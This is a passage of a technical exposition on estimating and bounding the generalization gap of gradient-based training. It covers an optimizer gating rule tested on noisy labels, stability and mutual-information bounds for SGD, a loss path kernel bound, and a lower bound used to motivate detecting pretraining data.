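Excess loss here means population loss above the best achievable. For a parameter that should not have moved, the rule removes 85% of the excess loss caused by overfitting. For a parameter with a strong signal, it leaves the generalization gap unchanged and doubles the excess loss by stopping too early. In a model made of many such parameters, the rule lowers the total excess loss if more than about 54% of them are of the first kind. That may well be true of a large network with noisy labels, but it depends on the problem, and the leave-one-out identity does not guarantee it.

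### The version that runs

The published algorithm uses batch gradients instead of per-example gradients. It keeps Adam's running averages of the gradient, $m$, and of its square, and adds a third running average, $s$, of the squared difference between each batch gradient and the average so far. This estimates the variance of a whole batch's gradient. The algorithm updates parameters where $m^2>\alpha s$, with a gradual transition instead of a sharp cutoff. Storing a third vector increases the optimizer's own memory by half, despite the "no extra cost" stated in the abstract.

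Replacing the batch mean with a running average changes how strict the test is. At Adam's usual setting of $\beta_1=0.9$, the noise in $m$ has about 1/19 of the variance of a single batch gradient. Litman and Guo derive $\alpha=1$ for fresh data. A parameter whose gradient is pure noise would then pass only if $m$ were more than four standard deviations from zero, which almost never happens. For a fixed dataset they derive $\alpha=b/(n-b)$. With 50,000 examples in batches of 128, $\alpha$ is 0.0026, and more than 80% of pure-noise parameters pass at any given step. The algorithm can therefore be much stricter or much looser than the rule it approximates, depending on the $\alpha$ the user sets.

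### Experiments with noisy labels

Litman and Guo compared the algorithm with AdamW, the version of Adam with separate weight decay, on tasks where ordinary training is known to fit noise or to generalize late.

| Task | Measure | AdamW | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division modulo 97 | steps to 95% held-out accuracy | 29,450 | 5,950 |
| Preference tuning with 30% of labels swapped | final accuracy on clean preferences | 0.566 | 0.641 |
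| Differential equation with noisy initial data | iterations to a relative error of 0.40 | 3,300 | 1,400 |

The division task is a standard example of grokking, in which a network fits its training examples long before it does well on new ones. A two-layer transformer was trained on a quarter of the roughly 9,300 possible problems, so it saw each example many times at any usual batch size. The largest speed-up, nearly fivefold, therefore comes from a setting where the independence assumption fails. Litman and Guo do not state how many runs that figure is based on.

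A shorter delay is also weak evidence for their explanation, because quite different changes shorten it too. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* attributes the delay to growth in the network's raw output scores, and reports that the network generalizes quickly under a training rule that prevents this growth.

In the preference experiment, Litman and Guo trained a language model with half a billion parameters on pairs of responses labeled to show which was better, and swapped the labels in 30% of the training pairs. Over three seeds, the new rule was more accurate than AdamW and moved the model's implied rewards about a third as far from their starting values. Both methods used the same hyperparameters, and the new rule shrinks updates, so AdamW with a lower learning rate might also have drifted less. Smaller steps probably don't fully explain the results, because the new rule reached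 a lasting accuracy of 0.55 after 75 steps, while AdamW needed 225.

For the differential equation, Litman and Guo did tune AdamW, over four learning rates. The new rule was 2.4 times faster than AdamW at the best of these rates. Without its warm-up phase, the new rule needed 2,500 iterations, making it only 1.3 times faster, and its lowest error was 0.298, against 0.309 for AdamW. Much of the advantage in this test therefore came from the warm-up.

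The pattern was similar in removing noise from images and in predicting a chaotic system from noisy measurements. AdamW improved at first and then began to fit the noise, while the new rule improved and did not get worse later. Soft thresholding would have this effect when most of what remains to be fitted is noise. The experiments are weaker evidence about clean data, where stopping short of the training average has a drawback and little benefit.

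No one seems to have independently replicated Litman and Guo's work yet, or published a detailed criticism of it. *Moment-Guided Optimizers for Noisy Deep Learning* (2026) tries a related idea, scaling Adam's updates by how consistently each parameter's gradient keeps its sign. It uses one model and one dataset with symmetric noise, and it selects models on validation data. Users of Litman and Guo's algorithm also have to choose a learning rate, $\alpha$ and the gate strength, and the usual way to choose these is with held-out data.

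### An estimate for the whole run

The one-step rule does not say how large the gap is at the end of training. For that, Litman and Guo derive a separate estimate that needs no retraining. It asks how the final loss on example $i$ would respond if the example had slightly less weight throughout the run:

$$J_{ii}=\frac1n\int_0^Tp_i(\tau)\cdot\nabla\ell_i(w(\tau))\,d\tau,\qquad\frac{dp_i}{d\tau}=H_S\,p_i,\qquad p_i(T)=\nabla\ell_i(w(T)).$$

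The vector $p_i$ equals the example's gradient at the end of the run, and the equation propagates it backward in time. It shrinks quickly in directions of high curvature, because later training erases the effect of early updates there. The average of $J_{ii}$ over the training set estimates the generalization gap. After long training to a well-defined minimum, $J_{ii}$ becomes $g_i^\top H_S^{-1}g_i/n$, and its average is Takeuchi's formula.

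This supplies the single-run calculation missing from Yang and Chaudhari's experiments, but it takes a lot of computation. Each example has its own final gradient and so needs its own backward solve through the stored history of the run, although Litman and Guo write that one backward solve yields every entry. It takes less computation to change the weights of all examples at once by random signs and follow the effect forward. One such forward solve gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of the sum of the $J_{ii}$.

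The estimate also extrapolates from a small change in an example's weight to removing the example. This extrapolation is accurate when no single example has much influence on the fit. But for least squares with 50 parameters and 100 examples, the estimated gap is 0.5, about a third of the exact value of 1.52.

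## Guaranteed bounds built from the same statistics

The formulas so far approximate the gap and can be too low or too high. For example, Takeuchi's formula is too low for least squares with many parameters, and the linear rule is far too high for long runs. A bound is a value that the gap cannot exceed as long as certain assumptions hold. It can still be too large to be useful, such as a bound of 8 when the loss never exceeds 2.

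### Stability under replacing one example

By the replace-one identity, the expected gap is the average change in the loss on one example after a training example is replaced. An algorithm is "uniformly stable" if replacing any one training example, in any dataset, changes the loss on any possible example by at most $\beta$. The expected gap of such an algorithm is therefore also at most $\beta$.

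Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, calculate $\beta$ for SGD with one example per step. Assume that the loss is convex, that no gradient is longer than $g_{\max}$, that no curvature exceeds $\lambda_{\max}$, and that $\eta\le2/\lambda_{\max}$. Run SGD on two datasets that differ in one example, with the same random choices in both runs. In most steps both runs draw the same example, and for a convex loss such a step cannot move them further apart. With probability $1/n$ they draw the example that differs, and the distance between them grows by at most $2\eta g_{\max}$. The expected distance is therefore at most $2g_{\max}/n$ times the sum of the learning rates. The loss changes by at most $g_{\max}$ times the distance, so

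$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}]\le\frac{2g_{\max}^2}{n}\sum_t\eta_t .$$

This bound is the linear rule $\eta t\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma/n$ with the average variance replaced by twice the largest possible squared gradient. If the curvature is at least $\lambda_{\min}$ in every direction, shared steps bring the two runs closer together, and the bound becomes $2g_{\max}^2/(\lambda_{\min}n)$ however long training lasts. Takeuchi's formula is at most $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma/(\lambda_{\min}n)$, which has the same form.

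For 100 tosses of the coin, with $\eta=0.1$ and starting from $w=0$, every gradient has norm at most 2. After 1000 steps, the true expected gap is 0.01. The bound that uses the curvature is 0.08, and the bound that assumes only convexity is 8, which is four times the largest possible loss.

Uniform stability also fails for very simple problems. If we estimate the mean of a normal variable, one extreme example can change the loss by any amount, so no finite $\beta$ exists. Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, use an average instead. Let $q$ be the mean squared change in the parameters after replacing one example. For non-negative losses with curvature at most $\lambda_{\max}$, an earlier lemma by Lei and Ying gives, for any $\rho>0$,

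$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}]\le\frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}[L_S]+\frac{\lambda_{\max}+\rho}{2}\,q .$$

For the mean of 100 draws with variance 1, $q$ is 0.0002 and the expected training loss is 0.495. The best $\rho$ is about 70, which gives a bound of 0.014, 42% above the true gap of 0.010.

Hardt and colleagues conjectured that momentum might speed up training but worsen generalization. For smooth convex losses, Lei and colleagues prove that SGD with momentum is stable. Their bounds match the known ones for plain SGD up to a factor of $(1-\text{momentum})^{-3/2}$, which is about 32 at the usual momentum of 0.9.

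### Why non-convex losses are harder

When the loss is not convex, even a shared step can multiply the distance between the two runs by up to $1+\eta\lambda_{\max}$. If $\eta\lambda_{\max}=1$, the distance could double at every step, and the bound would grow about a billionfold in 30 steps.

Hardt and colleagues avoid this growth by assuming a learning rate of at most $c/t$ at step $t$. The chance that SGD samples the differing example within the first $t_0$ steps is at most $t_0/n$. The runs are identical until that happens, and by then the learning rate is usually small. With $c=1/\lambda_{\max}$ and a loss between 0 and 1, the bound is of order $\sqrt T/n$ after $T$ steps. For five million steps on 50,000 examples, this is about 0.045, ignoring constant factors.

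The assumption is very restrictive, though. Over those five million steps, the learning rates add up to only $16/\lambda_{\max}$, the same total as 16 steps at a constant rate of $1/\lambda_{\max}$.

### Mutual information and imaginary noise

A second kind of bound measures how much the trained parameters reveal about the training set. The mutual information $I(W;S)$ is the average reduction in uncertainty about the dataset $S$ from learning the parameters $W$. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, building on work by Russo and Zou, proved that

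$$|\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}]|\le\sqrt{\frac{2R^2\,I(W;S)}{n}} .$$

Here $R$ limits how widely the loss on one example can vary at fixed parameters. For a bounded loss, $R$ can be half the range of the loss. For two coin tosses, $R$ is 1 and the fitted prediction is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. This prediction's mutual information with the tosses is 1.04 nats, so the bound is 1.02, about twice the true gap.

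For continuous data and a deterministic algorithm, the mutual information is usually infinite, for the same reason that the covariance bound was. Random noise in the parameters makes it finite. We could add noise to every update, as in stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, but this raises the training loss. Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, instead leave SGD unchanged and add noise only in the proof, where they apply the inequality to an imaginary noisy copy of SGD's path.

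Take one full-batch step from a fixed starting point, followed by Gaussian noise of variance $\nu^2$ in every direction. The dataset affects the result only by shifting the centre of the noise by $-\eta(g_S-G)$ from where the population gradient would put it. Gaussian noise hides a shift well if the shift is short compared with $\nu$, and the information is at most

$$\frac{\eta^2\,\mathbb{E}|g_S-G|^2}{2\nu^2}=\frac{\eta^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}{2n\nu^2}.$$

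The chain rule for information adds one such term per step, so the bound contains the gradient variance summed over all steps. The bound counts early steps in full, although the contraction described earlier removes much of their effect on the gap. The bound of Neu and colleagues has larger constants and an extra term for how much the population gradient changes when the accumulated noise moves the parameters. Wang and Mao (2021), in *On the Generalization of Models Trained with SGD*, replace the variance and this extra term with a single measure of gradient spread. This measure is larger at first but, unlike the extra term, usually vanishes as training proceeds.

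The inequality covers only the noisy parameters. To get a bound for the actual parameters, we add a term for the noise's effect on the two losses at the end of the run. If $\nu^2$ now denotes the noise's total variance per direction, the noise changes the training loss by about $\tfrac12\nu^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,H_S$ and the population loss by about $\tfrac12\nu^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,H$. The added term is the absolute difference between these changes. More noise hides more information but makes this term larger. The term grows more slowly at a flat minimum, so we can use more noise there.

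The earlier example with $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma=50$, $n=1000$ and $\eta=0.1$ shows how much the method loses. One step creates a gap of 0.005. Let $R=1$, let the curvature be 1 in 10,000 directions, and assume only that noise does not lower the population loss. The bound is then

$$\frac{R\,\eta\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}}{n\nu}+\tfrac12\nu^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,H_S=\frac{0.00071}{\nu}+5000\,\nu^2 .$$

The best noise level is $\nu=0.004$, which gives a bound of 0.26, about 50 times the true gap. This ratio grows with more data, because the optimized bound falls as $n^{-2/3}$ while the gap falls as $1/n$.

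Neu and colleagues acknowledge such losses. For small batches and about $n$ steps, they obtain a rate of $n^{-1/3}$, and only with a learning rate proportional to $1/n$. For convex losses, stability analysis gives a rate of $1/\sqrt n$ at much larger learning rates. Their bound also improves as batches grow, while in practice large batches often generalize worse. The bound doesn't explain why SGD would reach parameters where the bound is small.

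### Moving the parameters along flat directions

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*, tested these bounds on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. As they reduced the batch size, the measured gap fell but Wang and Mao's bound rose. The summed gradient variance caused the mismatch.

Their own bound adds a hypothetical shift, chosen separately for each run after it ends, that moves the trained parameters towards their average over training sets. In a direction with curvature $\lambda$, the shift removes a share $\kappa/(\kappa+\lambda)$ of the deviation from that average, where $\kappa$ is an adjustable constant. It therefore removes most of the dataset's influence in flat directions, where moving the parameters hardly changes the loss. The bound then adds noise as before and includes a penalty for both the shift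 and the noise.

| Bound | Size of the variance term | Best noise variance per step |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Mao | about 1 | $1.5\times10^{-5}$ |
| Neu and colleagues, from final parameters only | about $10^{-2}$ | $1.4\times10^{-6}$ |
| Peng and colleagues | about $10^{-8}$ | $1.9\times10^{-10}$ |

The second row uses the variance of the final parameters instead of a sum over steps. In these experiments, its variance term was a hundred times smaller than Wang and Mao's, because the gradient noise from different steps partly cancels. Neu and colleagues had expected this version to be much weaker than their main result.

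Peng and colleagues report that their bound exceeded the measured gap by only a few percent, and that it followed the gap as they changed the learning rate and batch size. This agreement is not very impressive, because in those comparisons the bound's term for the shift nearly equals the gap itself. The term is the change in training loss minus the change in population loss, which equals the gap of the trained model minus the gap of the shifted model. $\kappa$ was so large that the shift moved each model almost all the way to the average in every direction, steep or flat. The average hardly depends on any one training set, so its gap is close to zero, and subtracting it leaves almost exactly the trained model's gap. Peng and colleagues estimate the term on held-out images. They name the dependence on population gradients as their main limitation and note that the term makes up most of the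 bound.

Using the same held-out data did not improve the older bounds. The estimated trace of the population Hessian was orders of magnitude larger than the trace of the training Hessian. Without the absolute value, the noise penalty became negative, and the optimal bound was minus infinity. Peng and colleagues suspect that the second-order approximation fails at the noise levels these bounds require.

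The shift is more useful in theory. For full-batch gradient descent on some convex losses with kinks, earlier information-theoretic bounds stay above a constant however large $n$ is. Shifting the parameters to their average over draws of one example, with the others fixed, removes all information about that example. This leaves a stability bound, $8g_{\max}^2(\eta\sqrt T+\eta T/n)$, which with suitable settings gives the best possible rate of $1/\sqrt n$ for the excess population loss.

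### A bound from training gradients alone

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel*, derive a bound whose main term needs no held-out data. Under gradient flow, the total fall in the loss on any example $z$ is the average over training examples of

$$K_T(z,z_i)=\int_0^T\nabla\ell(w(t),z)\cdot\nabla\ell(w(t),z_i)\,dt ,$$

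which they call the "loss path kernel". They use stability to show that this kernel changes little from one dataset to another. This leaves a fairly small set of loss functions that training could produce, and a standard measure of how well such a set can fit random signs then limits the gap.

Let $D$ be the fall in training loss over the run and $V=\int_0^T\mathrm{tr}\,\hat\Sigma\,dt$ the accumulated gradient variance across the training set. The main term of the bound can be written as

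$$\Gamma=2\sqrt{\frac{D\,(D+V)}{n}} .$$

For losses between 0 and 1 with bounded gradients and curvature, the gap is at most $\Gamma+\epsilon+3\sqrt{\ln(4n/\delta)/(2n)}$ with probability $1-\delta$. This bound applies to a single dataset, not only on average. The remainder $\epsilon$ shrinks quickly with $n$ for short runs, but for non-convex losses it does not shrink if the training time grows in proportion to $n$.

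In the earlier problem with 50 copies of each of two examples, $D$ and $V$ are both ½ at the end of training, so $\Gamma$ is 0.14. The true expected gap is practically zero, because contraction removes the variance's contribution. At 95% confidence, the last term adds another 0.64, so the full bound exceeds the initial loss of ½.

Chen and colleagues trained a network with 400 hidden units on 4000 images of cats and dogs. $\Gamma$ and the measured gap both rose and then levelled off, and $\Gamma$ was larger when the labels were noisier. An older bound based on the size of the weights gave 12,557 for the same network. But the comparison plots only $\Gamma$. The confidence term would add 0.12 at 95% confidence, and $\epsilon$ would add more. So $\Gamma$ is better evidence of how the gap changes between runs than of its size.

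### A lower bound

The gap also has a guaranteed minimum under some conditions. Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}]\ge\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}{2\lambda_{\max}n}-\varepsilon ,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the gradient covariance at the population minimum $w^*$, $\lambda_{\max}$ limits the curvature of the training loss near $w^*$, and $\varepsilon$ is how far the final training loss is above its minimum, on average.

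The training gradient at $w^*$ is entirely sampling error, and its average squared length is $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma/n$. One gradient descent step from there with learning rate $1/\lambda_{\max}$ lowers the training loss by at least $1/(2\lambda_{\max})$ times the gradient's squared length. The minimum training loss is therefore below $L(w^*)$ by at least $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma/(2\lambda_{\max}n)$ on average, and no parameters have a population loss below $L(w^*)$.

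The proof uses only the half of Takeuchi's gap that comes from the lower training loss, and it replaces the curvature in every direction with the largest curvature. For 100 coin tosses, the resulting lower bound is 0.005, half the true gap. The bound is also 0.005 for each of the two-parameter models A, B and C, although Takeuchi's formula gives gaps of 0.02, 1.00 and 0.02.

Ke and colleagues use the bound to motivate a test for whether a text was in a language model's training data. The test score is the model's loss on the text minus a multiple of its predictive uncertainty, and a low score counts as evidence that the model was trained on the text. The bound probably guarantees nothing for such models. After a single pass over a huge corpus, the training loss is usually far above the lowest value the network could reach by memorizing, so $\varepsilon$ is likely much larger than a term that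 shrinks as $1/n$.
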